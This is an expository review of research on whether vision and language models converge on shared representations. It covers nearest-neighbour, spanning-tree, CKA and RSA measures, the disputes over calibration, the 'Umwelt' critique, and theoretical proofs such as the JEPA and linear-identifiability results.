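A minimum spanning tree connects all n items with n − 1 links and the least possible total length. You can build one by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and linking each pair that earlier links don't already connect. The overlap is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

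Model P places the five animals from the earlier example on a line in the order dog, wolf, cat, trout, jellyfish. Model Q places them in the order dog, cat, wolf, trout, jellyfish. Each model's tree links each animal to the next one on its line. Both trees contain the links wolf–cat and trout–jellyfish, so the overlap is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Shuffling the items would give an average overlap of 0.4 with five items, but only about 0.002 with 1,024.

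You et al. call the tree global because it must connect every item. For example, land animals might form a tight cluster and sea animals a distant one. If each cluster has more than k members, every animal's k nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster, so the neighbour score contains no information about how the clusters connect. The tree, however, must include a link between them.

For the distance-aware versions, they first divide all distances in a model by a typical large distance (the 90th percentile). A shared link between items i and j then counts not as 1 but as

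$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_f(i,j) - \log D_g(i,j)|}{t}\right)$$

where D is the rescaled distance in each model and t sets the tolerance. If a link is 20 per cent longer in one model than in the other, it counts as 0.83 at t = 1, as 0.16 at t = 0.1, and as practically nothing at t = 0.01.

They applied this to the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration. On relations alone, every pair beat chance at both scales, and larger models generally scored higher. The table gives the share of the relations-only score that remains at each tolerance, and the average correlation between the score and language-model size within a family.

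| Tolerance t | Score kept, local | Score kept, global | Correlation with size, local | Correlation with size, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations only | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The score falls partly because a stricter test gives less credit for the same mismatch. The fall in the correlations is more informative, because larger models would keep their lead if strictness merely shrank every score by the same factor, and they largely lose it. The local and global columns fall at much the same rate, which supports the claim that distance matters more than scale. Local and global results differ clearly only at the strictest setting, where 183 pairs still beat chance locally and 82 globally.

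The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models, where the scores kept at t = 0.1 were 29.3 per cent locally and 29.1 per cent globally. It also held with cosine similarities in place of distances.

Given these results, larger models may well be converging on rough distances, but the evidence is against convergence on precise ones. At t = 1, where a link that differs by 20 per cent still gets most of the credit, similarity rises with model size almost as clearly as it does for relations alone.

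### Objections to both tests

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question how much global structure the spanning tree captures. They prove that the tree always contains the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour. In model P above, three of the tree's four links are of this kind, and only cat–trout connects two groups. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. The overlap between trees is therefore mostly overlap between nearest neighbours, which would explain why You and colleagues' local and global scores ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (a correlation of 0.968).

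The remaining links connect separate groups, so they are the most direct test of global structure. Models shared more of them than chance would predict in at least 93 per cent of pairs. Shi and colleagues also tested whether this sharing increases with model size in the BLOOMZ family, but the result was inconclusive. There is therefore evidence that models have similar global structure, but hardly any that they are converging.

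They object to how Gröger's retest combines calibration with the search for the best layers. CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer, and the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the calibration threshold. The best real score may come from a different pair, so a model can lose credit because of a layer that played no part in its score.

| Language-model family | Trend of CKA with size, before calibration | After calibration |
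|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in three families and left it almost intact in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in each of the four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes, too few for statistical significance.

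The two teams' figures for the unbiased version of CKA are hard to reconcile. Its chance level is zero in every layer, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Calibration moved the trend by 0.06 or less in Shi and colleagues' tests, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' tests. Shi's team measured how CKA changed with model size within each family, while Gröger's team measured how it changed with skill across all language models, which may explain some of the gap.

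Huh's procedure clips extreme values in the vectors before scaling them to unit length, and this step can reverse the trend with model size for both CKA and the neighbour score. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is one model family at one depth, but it suggests that the neighbour trend is less secure than its survival under calibration implied.

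Shi and colleagues also tested an explanation that Gröger's team had offered for the mismatch in distances. Different training objectives might stretch distances by different amounts while preserving their order. If so, a single curve should convert one model's distances into the other's. But after a straight-line conversion, the best curve explained at most about another 0.1 per cent of the discrepancy. The disagreement between vision and language models is irregular, and it affects the order of distances as well as their size. That fits the low scores in Huh's original comparison, where models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. *Back into Plato's Cave* also points out that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a fairly coarse test.

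### Language models compared with each other

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), which trains small transformers on artificial languages, cites Gröger's conclusion as a reason to prefer local measures to CKA. But when researchers compare real language models with each other, the models agree most on the broad arrangement of items.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used a form of RSA that can count all pairs of sentences or only near neighbours, which puts local and global results on the same scale. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs. It fell to 0.31 when neighbourhoods covered a fifth of the collection and to 0.10 when they covered 0.5%.

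Part of that drop is probably statistical. Near neighbours differ little in distance, so a small error can change their order. Agreement also fell much less when Wu and Khosla chose the groups by meaning. The correlation was 0.50 among paraphrases of one sentence, about the same as among unrelated sentences (0.48). It was 0.33 among sentences that shared only their grammatical form.

Wu and Khosla point out that their result doesn't contradict Gröger's. They measured how much models agree at each scale, whereas Gröger's team measured whether agreement rises as models improve. Models of every size could agree strongly on the broad arrangement of items and, as they improve, converge only on which items are near each other.

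Width can't explain the broad agreement here, since RSA's chance level is near zero. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports a similar figure for ten language models, a rank correlation of 0.62 between their distances in middle-layer representations. The correlation was 0.88 for their output probabilities.

High CKA between language models is hard to interpret because untrained models can show it too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random starting weights, and attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design. Some of the 0.864 could be chance similarity due to width, which calibration would remove, but calibration would not remove any similarity that arises because untrained networks of the same design receive the same text.

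## The case that vision and language models share only broad categories

In Gröger's retest, the nearest-neighbour score was the measure that kept its upward trend after calibration. Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this score, as researchers have used it, is much coarser than its name suggests. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a 1,024-item collection, which may be enough to separate cars from churches but not one car from another. They conclude that vision and language models share the same broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently.

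Koepke and colleagues borrow the term Umwelt from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who wrote in the 1930s that every animal lives in its own Umwelt, the world as that kind of creature perceives it. A tick perceives differences in temperature, and a bat perceives echoes. Huh and colleagues treat images and text as two shadows of one reality. Koepke and colleagues treat them as two Umwelten that overlap in places, and neither has to be a poor copy of the other.

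Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, use the same idea to explain why brains and neural networks resemble each other. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red. A network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its design, training data and objective. Two systems should come to share representations where these constraints overlap, so one would expect partial agreement. The remaining differences should look like error if there is one best representation, but they should be systematic if each system suits its own constraints. The hypothesis is hard to refute, though, because Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal and would attribute those to overlapping constraints too.

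### Why a larger collection is a finer test

Suppose that one item in a hundred is a car, and that a vision model and a language model both place cars closer to other cars than to anything else. The vision model arranges cars by pose and the language model arranges them by make, and pose and make are unrelated. Now consider one car's nearest neighbours in each model.

| Items in the collection | Other cars | k | Expected score |
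|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

In the small collection, both models pick the ten other cars because nothing closer is available. In the large one, each picks ten of 10,000 cars by its own criterion, and the expected overlap is 10/10,000. Raising k to 10,000 restores the perfect score because both sets again contain every car. The models are the same in all three rows, but as the collection grows, the score measures agreement on finer and finer distinctions unless k grows with it.

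Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures from Huh's study and searched for their neighbours in larger collections, up to 15 million pictures from the web. They compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA 3B, a language model. With k, the number of nearest neighbours, set to 10, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that remained in the large collections were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers' filter had missed. When k was instead set to 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed about the same.

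A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than expected by chance among 15 million items, so the two models clearly have something in common. But models that arranged items identically would have the same neighbours for each item in a collection of any size.

Any two models might disagree more on a finer test, so the result needs a baseline. For this, Koepke and colleagues compared models from the same modality, and the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. In two sizes of OpenLLaMA, about 60 per cent of captions had the same nearest neighbour throughout. When only the nearest neighbour was counted (k = 1), scores between modalities fell by a factor of about 50, while scores within a modality fell by a factor of two at most.

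The two OpenLLaMA models are an easy case because they belong to the same family. They also receive the same captions, so part of the fall in scores between vision and language models could come from what the captions leave out. To check, the team had Google's Gemini describe a million of the pictures in about 500 words each. These longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. They also fell with language models from the Gemma and Mistral families, and in smaller tests that paired text with video and with sound.

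If this is right, the "local" similarity that remained after Gröger's calibration and the "global" similarity that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap. That would fit the finding by You et al. that local and global scores ranked pairs of models almost identically. Any convergence between the two modalities also seems to concern the broad arrangement. Among a million items, the link between a language model's skill and its similarity to DINOv2 disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000.

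### The trend check on 55 language models

Koepke and colleagues also returned to the original small collection and asked whether Huh's trend had continued. They fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the 2024 study, predicting similarity to DINOv2 from a model's score on a benchmark. Then they used the line to predict the similarity of 36 newer models. They measured its success as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

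where $a_i$ is a model's actual similarity score, $\hat a_i$ the line's prediction and $\bar a$ the average of the models being predicted. Perfect predictions give 1. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better than using the line.

| Benchmark | 19 older models | 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (text prediction) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
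| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to what language models train on, but not on the other four. Even on those two, it depends on using the nearest-neighbour score. With calibrated RSA or CKA, the newer models gave negative values on all six benchmarks.

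Negative values show that the old line predicts badly, which could happen even if similarity were still rising, but more slowly than the line predicts. The smoothed curves that the team drew through all 55 models for RSA and CKA are better evidence for a plateau, because they flatten out among the newer models. Chat training and similar refinements are not the cause, since newer models without them also departed from the line. The choice of vision model could be the cause, because the team tested only DINOv2, in four sizes. The language models were all open ones, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so the check doesn't cover the strongest current systems.

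### Several captions for one picture

Huh's test paired each picture with one caption. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 computer-written captions for each photograph and another with 12 generated images for each text. The nearest-neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions, and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images.

This drop isn't strong evidence that the models disagree. If a text has a dozen images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may all be other images of the same text. The text appears only once, so its neighbours have to be different texts. The two sets then can't match, however similar the models are. RSA and CKA, which don't count neighbours, barely changed on the same data. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a limitation of the score. It is a reason to distrust nearest-neighbour results on any data where one item has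 several good counterparts, as most pictures and texts do.

### Fine detail in ImageNet

To find out what the models do share, the team used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and had Gemini describe each photograph at several lengths, from one sentence to over 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and again used pairs of models from the same modality as the standard. They call the agreement within a modality a ceiling because two models that receive different kinds of data are unlikely to agree more than two good models that receive the same kind.

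Language models agree closely with each other. The researchers took the photographs of one class at a time and tested whether different models ranked the distances between descriptions of them in the same order. Six language models from several families agreed at 0.94 to 0.98. The case for separate Umwelten is therefore about vision and language, and gives no reason to think that language models differ from each other in fine detail.

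But those figures probably don't hold for text in general. The models processed the same descriptions, all written by Gemini, and could agree on which ones are alike partly because those descriptions share wording. Wu and Khosla's correlations on web text were much lower.

Between vision and language, agreement depended heavily on the measure. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the vision ceiling by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. One can see why by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components, the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, then second most, and so on:

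$$\text{CKA} = \sum_{i,j} \hat\lambda_i\,\hat\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

Here $u_i$ lists the positions of all the items along component i of one model, scaled to length 1, and $w_j$ does the same for component j of the other. The weights $\hat\lambda_i$ and $\hat\mu_j$ are the components' variances, each divided by the square root of the sum of that model's squared variances. Suppose both models have three components with variances 10, 3 and 1. If they agree perfectly on the first and not at all on the others, CKA is 100/(100 + 9 + 1), or 0.91. The first component has 71 per cent of the variance but contributes 91 per cent of the maximum score. RSA compares the order of distances between items. Many pairs of items are almost equally far apart on the large components, so the small components determine how those pairs are ordered.

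The researchers then rebuilt each model's representations one component at a time, starting with the largest. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with only three components, which supplied 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. With all the components included, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA fell by 0.01.

Adding the smaller components lowered RSA between models of the same modality by only 0.02 for vision and 0.003 for language. This is the best evidence that these components aren't just noise, which would also lower the agreement between vision and language models. Models evidently share this finer structure within a modality but not across modalities, which is the sort of systematic difference that Bosch and colleagues would predict.

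Koepke and colleagues also argue that missing information can't explain the gap. Lengthening the descriptions to about 100 to 250 words brought the two modalities closer, but further detail made little difference. I'm wary of relying too heavily on that plateau, because one model wrote all the descriptions and may leave out the same things at any length. The language models' vectors are also averages over all the words in a description, which could blur small details in a long one.

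Their own figures also complicate the claim that the disagreement lies within categories. When they computed RSA separately inside each class, vision and language reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for the whole collection. When they replaced each class by its average, the result was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language therefore agree about as well on photographs within one class as on the class averages. The largest shortfall appears when individual photographs from all the classes are ranked together. The idea that the two modalities share broad structure but not fine structure therefore fits the components better than the categories.

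### Better captions and the link with skill

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reply that the trend for alignment to rise with a language model's skill depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, using 1,024 pictures at a time and k = 10. Their main measure of skill was MMLU, one of the benchmarks on which Huh's trend had not continued.

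| Captions | Correlation between skill and similarity |
|---|---|
| DOCCI (long, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about a tenth of the length | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia (short and noisy) | 0.46 |
| CC3M (short, computer-written) | 0.26 |

The shortened captions describe the same pictures in far fewer words, yet the correlation hardly drops, so length alone can't explain the difference between datasets. Herbst and colleagues think the difference depends on whether captions are clean and describe what is visible. Measurements from *Back into Plato's Cave* support them. RSA between language models was 0.92 to 0.99 with Gemini's descriptions of the original Wikipedia pictures, but fell to 0.75 for a pair from different families with the original captions. The original captions are therefore a poor basis for comparing language models with vision models.

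Still, with only 21 models, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.85, and a correlation of 0.46 with one from about 0 to 0.75, so the difference between DOCCI and Wikipedia could be partly due to chance. The calculation also pools older and newer models, so a strong correlation across the whole group doesn't rule out a plateau among the newest. The line fitted to 19 older models was meant to detect such a plateau.

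The link also depends on the skill being tested. On DOCCI, similarity correlated at 0.73 with scores on ARC's science questions but did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that vision and language models share knowledge of what things are like, which helps with science questions but does little for arithmetic. This narrows Huh's claim, since GSM8K was one of the two tests on which the 2024 study reported a link.

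On the Wikipedia pictures, the similarity was concentrated in the later layers, and about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions were enough to preserve most of it. Compressing the vectors much further made the nearest-neighbour score collapse. Shared neighbourhoods therefore seem to need many more than three broad axes, even though three components gave the best RSA on ImageNet.

With good captions, the best scores between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, about twice those in Huh's study. Some pairs of separately trained models scored higher than CLIP, which learned from images and captions together. Pairs of models from the same modality scored around 0.5.

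The two teams disagree less than it might appear. Herbst and colleagues have shown that, with good captions, more skilled language models tend to resemble vision models more closely when similarity is measured by comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. They cite the enlargement test but don't challenge its result, because they keep to the ratio at which scores are stable. Koepke and colleagues have shown that this similarity doesn't extend to close neighbours in a large collection, and that vision and language models rank distances less similarly than models of the same modality do. Their evidence for a plateau is weaker because it relies on the noisy Wikipedia captions.

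Phillip Isola, one of the four who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, has since co-written a paper that accepts much of this. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matches images to texts without any paired examples, and reports that the geometry the two share is mainly coarse. Clusters of items corresponded more consistently than individual neighbourhoods.

### What vision models share with each other

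Broad concepts also seem to be the most widely shared among vision models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. They broke down each model's table of similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions, each of which assigns a weight to every photograph. They then scored how reliably each dimension recurred in the other models.

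People then looked at the photographs that scored highest on a sample of these dimensions. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80 per cent grouped photographs by a concept, such as animals or food, or by a concept together with a visual feature. People could find no pattern in 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least. The choice of photographs may favour concepts somewhat, since the collection has 12 pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object.

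Larger or more accurate models didn't have more of the recurring dimensions, which counts against convergence with scale, at least among vision models. Dimensions peculiar to one model also mattered about as much as those that recurred across many, since removing either kind did similar damage to the reconstruction of the model's similarities.

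## Proofs that separately trained models must agree, and what they assume

Only a proof could show that trained models must be similar, because measurements show only how similar they are. Huh and colleagues derived this result for one idealised learner, which sorts pairs of observations. In October 2026 Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published a broader theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a design that LeCun proposed in 2022 and that both authors promote.

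A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that its designers treat as views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph. Its encoder, the network that turns an input into a vector, learns to give the two inputs in a pair similar vectors. A second term in the training error stops the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

### One world, one training problem

Suppose that the world has a finite number of states z, and that modality m shows each state as one input $g_m(z)$, such as a photograph or a caption. The encoder f for that modality minimises

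$$L_m(f) = E_{(z,z')\sim\pi_m}\,\|f(g_m(z)) - f(g_m(z'))\|^2 + \Omega(f)$$

where $\pi_m$ gives the frequency of each training pair and Ω is the term that keeps the vectors apart. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. Each input determines the state of the world, so no two states look the same.
2. The training pairs relate the same states, equally often, in every modality.
3. The best solution is unique up to rotation.

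There is then a single representation h* of the world such that the best encoder for each modality satisfies

$$f_m^*(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h^*(z)$$

where $Q_m$ is a rotation. An image encoder and a text encoder that never received each other's data would differ by one rotation.

In the proof, h(z) is the vector an encoder produces from its input for state z. The training error depends on the encoder only through h, and an encoder can produce any h because no two states share an input. Both encoders therefore minimise the same function of h, whatever their modalities. If that function has one best solution up to rotation, both encoders reach it.

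Separately trained encoders can disagree when the best solution isn't unique. Suppose an encoder gives each of three equally likely states, dog, wolf and trout, a single number, and the numbers must have mean 0 and variance 1. If dog often pairs with wolf, and trout pairs only with itself, the best solution is −0.71 for dog and wolf and 1.41 for trout, or the same numbers with the signs reversed. But if all three pair with each other equally often, every set of numbers with that mean and variance gives the same error. The text encoder could then put dog next to wolf while the image encoder puts wolf next to trout.

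### Real captions and photographs

Real data violate the first assumption. "A dog on a beach" fits many different photographs, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real modalities lose information. They extend the theorem to states with many inputs, such as several captions of one scene, but each caption must still determine the scene. The word "apple" is therefore still a problem, as it was for Huh's derivation, because it doesn't distinguish a red apple from a green one.

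The second assumption also fails in practice. Vision models usually learn from pairs of crops from one photograph, and language models from a text and its continuation, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of pairs to relate the same states. The states must also be equally common in both modalities, but people write about tax returns far more often than they photograph them.

When the two sets of pairs differ, a second theorem limits how far the encoders can disagree. The limit is low if the sets are similar and the solution is far from a tie like the one between dog, wolf and trout. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the disagreement never exceeded 18 per cent of the limit, so the limit is loose. Applying the theorem to real data would require a list of the world's states and how often each pair occurs.

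Uniqueness is harder to assess. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for encoders with uncorrelated coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, provided there is no tie. Their experiments use a different term to keep the vectors apart, for which they assume uniqueness. They concede that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

The theorem gives a condition under which perfectly trained encoders agree, and it doesn't include model size or skill as variables. The Platonic hypothesis, by contrast, predicts that models trained in the usual ways become more similar as they improve.

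### Good views and bad views

Balestriero and LeCun call a training pair a good view if it consists of two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for a photograph. A bad view consists of two parts or altered copies of a single observation, such as two fragments of one caption. The fragments share the writer's choice of words as well as the scene. An encoder trained on bad views may use some of its dimensions for wording, which has no counterpart in a photograph. If it uses r of its k dimensions this way, the squared error after the best rotation is at least 2r, compared with 2k for unrelated encoders.

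Next-token prediction comes out as a bad view. For a context c with vector h(c) and a next token y with vector $w_y$, the training error is

$$-\langle h(c), w_y\rangle + \log\sum_v e^{\langle h(c), w_v\rangle}$$

The first term pulls the context towards the token that follows it, and the second pushes it away from all tokens. This has the form of a JEPA in which each pair is a text and its continuation, written by the same author in the same style. The argument that such a model must waste dimensions on style is heuristic, because the proof about bad views assumes a single encoder for both members of a pair. Balestriero and LeCun treat the claim as a prediction to test.

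They trained the same small text encoder in three ways on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph, and compared each version with a separately trained image encoder. The mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction, against 0.010 by chance. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph, one after the other, raised its score only to 0.043, so it made little use of the information that the captions belong together.

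Wording explains part of the difference. The five captions per photograph provide an estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how much each representation depends on the scene rather than the particular caption. The scores were 0.80 for good views, 0.66 for bad views and 0.61 for next-token prediction. After the best rotation to the vision model DINOv2, the errors were 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3 respectively, while unrelated encoders would give 64. For the good-view encoder, wording guarantees an error of only 12.6, so most of its disagreement with DINOv2 may have other causes.

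An experiment with video suggests that agreement between models depends more on whether they learned from the same kind of pairs than on whether those pairs were good. Text and image encoders agreed most when both learned from good views, which for images meant different frames of a clip. But DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with an image encoder that had learned from crops (0.144) than with one that had learned from frames (0.132). This fits the theorem, which requires both models to learn from the same pairs, but fits less well with the idea that good views bring every model's representation closer to the world.

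### The scaling experiments

The largest runs used text from up to 940 million web images, with each image's original web description (alt-text) and two computer-generated captions. The encoders had 109 million parameters, and the test was Huh's original one on Wikipedia pictures. The good-view encoder scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, and next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million, about 42 times as many. The true ratio could be smaller, because the researchers didn't score the next-token model at any earlier point. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the ratio in tokens is about 14.

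After 900 million samples, the good-view encoder scored higher than much larger language models.

| Text model | Parameters | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Bad-view JEPA, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |

The good-view figure is an average over three runs. It excludes a fourth run, which used a different weight on the term that keeps vectors apart and reached only 0.121. The researchers then went back to the earlier weight. The average over all four runs is 0.168, still above the language models. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the good-view encoder.

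A more serious problem is the source of the good views, because the program that wrote two of the three texts uses CLIP's image encoder. The text encoder never received an image, but it learned from descriptions by a system trained on images paired with text. Results from smaller encoders, with 33 million parameters, show how much performance depends on the texts.

| Texts for each image | Images | Good views | Bad views |
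|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two computer-written captions | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two computer-written captions | 50 million | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Alt-text only (good views add a paraphrase) | 2.24 million | 0.060 | 0.055 |

Good views double the score only when they combine alt-text with computer-written captions. Two captions by the same program probably share a style, which would make them a worse pair than the definition suggests. Good views from the two computer-written captions did have a clear advantage on another test, which involved finding the right caption for a photograph after one rotation (38.6 against 32.5 per cent). I think good views help, but the comparison with 72-billion-parameter models partly reflects differences between the texts.

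Balestriero and LeCun also fitted a formula to the share R of photographs for which the encoder finds the right caption:

$$R = a + d\log M + b\log\left(1 + q^{\alpha}M^{\beta}N^{\gamma}/c\right)$$

M is the number of training samples, N the number of different images and q the share of good views. The formula, fitted on 45 runs, predicted 85 new runs about as accurately as repeating a run would have. It failed at 320 million samples, where it predicted 0.455 for an encoder trained only on good views and the actual result was 0.418. The researchers note that this run went through the same images 31 times, which the formula doesn't account for.

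### What equal predictions guarantee

Other theorems apply directly to language models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any model that computes the probability of token y after context x as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where f(x) is the context's vector at the last layer and g(y) the token's output vector. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. Two such models can differ by an invertible matrix and still make the same predictions, and Roeder and colleagues prove the converse. If two models with vectors of the same length give identical probabilities for every context and token, their last-layer representations can differ only by an invertible matrix.

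To see why, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens:

$$\log\frac{p(y_a\mid x)}{p(y_b\mid x)} = \big(g(y_a)-g(y_b)\big)\cdot f(x)$$

The two models agree on the left side, so they must agree on the right. With vectors of M numbers, choose M pairs of tokens and collect the differences between their output vectors as the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Then $L'^{\top}f'(x) = L^{\top}f(x)$ for every context. If both matrices are invertible,

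$$f'(x) = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}f(x) = A\,f(x)$$

and A is the same for every context. The models need more tokens than vector dimensions for this, which is easy to satisfy. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has vectors of 768 numbers.

The result guarantees that anything a linear formula can compute from one representation can also be computed from the other with a linear formula. It doesn't guarantee that distances between concepts are the same in both, or even that each concept has the same nearest neighbours. For example, if dog is at (0, 0), wolf at (1, 0) and cat at (0, 2), and A stretches the first axis by 3, then wolf moves to (3, 0) and dog's nearest neighbour changes from wolf to cat.

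As a test, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a score that ignores stretching. The last layers were much more similar than three earlier ones, as one would expect from the theorem. But all four models belong to one family, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them because their predictions and vector lengths differ. *All or None* (2024) extends the theorem to models with vectors of different lengths.

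What the shared representation contains depends on further assumptions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token. If the context nearly determines the concepts, the last-layer vector is approximately a linear function of each concept's log-probability given the context. Such a representation would be close to Huh's idea of a model of the events behind the data, although a short text often leaves much undetermined.

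Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain in a similar setting why concepts correspond to directions. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender, so either "king" or "queen" may follow. Suppose that the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Then, by the ratio formula above, the arrows from "queen" to "king" and from "woman" to "man" have the same inner product with each of those contexts' vectors, so the arrows are parallel in the space that these vectors span.

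Real odds vary; "nurse" and "soldier", for example, suggest different genders. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument that doesn't need equal odds. In a simplified part of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent turns all the arrows for one concept towards the same direction. They also argue that gradient descent makes the arrows for independent concepts nearly perpendicular, which the predictions alone would not require.

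### How training could fix the distances

If predictions don't determine distances, the training procedure might. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Most of the best solutions for such a network do not agree with each other, because stretching one layer's output and undoing the stretch in the next layer changes the representation but not the predictions. They show that stochastic gradient descent, which bases each correction on a few examples, nevertheless finds solutions that agree.

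This is because the method's random steps tend to lead to solutions with small gradients, where a slight change in the weights has little effect on the error for each example. Consider a network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that must multiply to 4. The squared gradient on each example is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 17 for the weights 1 and 4 but only 8 for 2 and 2. Noise in the training data keeps the gradients from vanishing, so training drifts towards the balanced pair. With matrices, the same tendency fixes how much each layer stretches the data, and leaves only rotation and overall size free.

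Under this theorem, two networks of different width and depth, trained on different views of the same data, end up with the same representation in every layer. The views must be invertible transformations of each other, so neither can lose information. The proof also requires the error that remains after training to be independent of the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that agreement fails for more general data. Real language models evidently don't meet these conditions, since an input's nearest neighbours are very different in early and late layers.

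Shi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and from a simple contrastive model. In the autoencoder, whether distances agree between runs depends on the training procedure. In the contrastive model, training with different objectives produces the same order of distances but different sizes. Tests in these two models confirmed the main predictions, but results from trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' conditions contradicted several of them.

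### Nearly equal outputs with different representations

Two real language models never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measure how much two models' probabilities differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) over the first model's predictions, where p and p′ are the probabilities given by the first and second models. Minimising the usual training error amounts to minimising this divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

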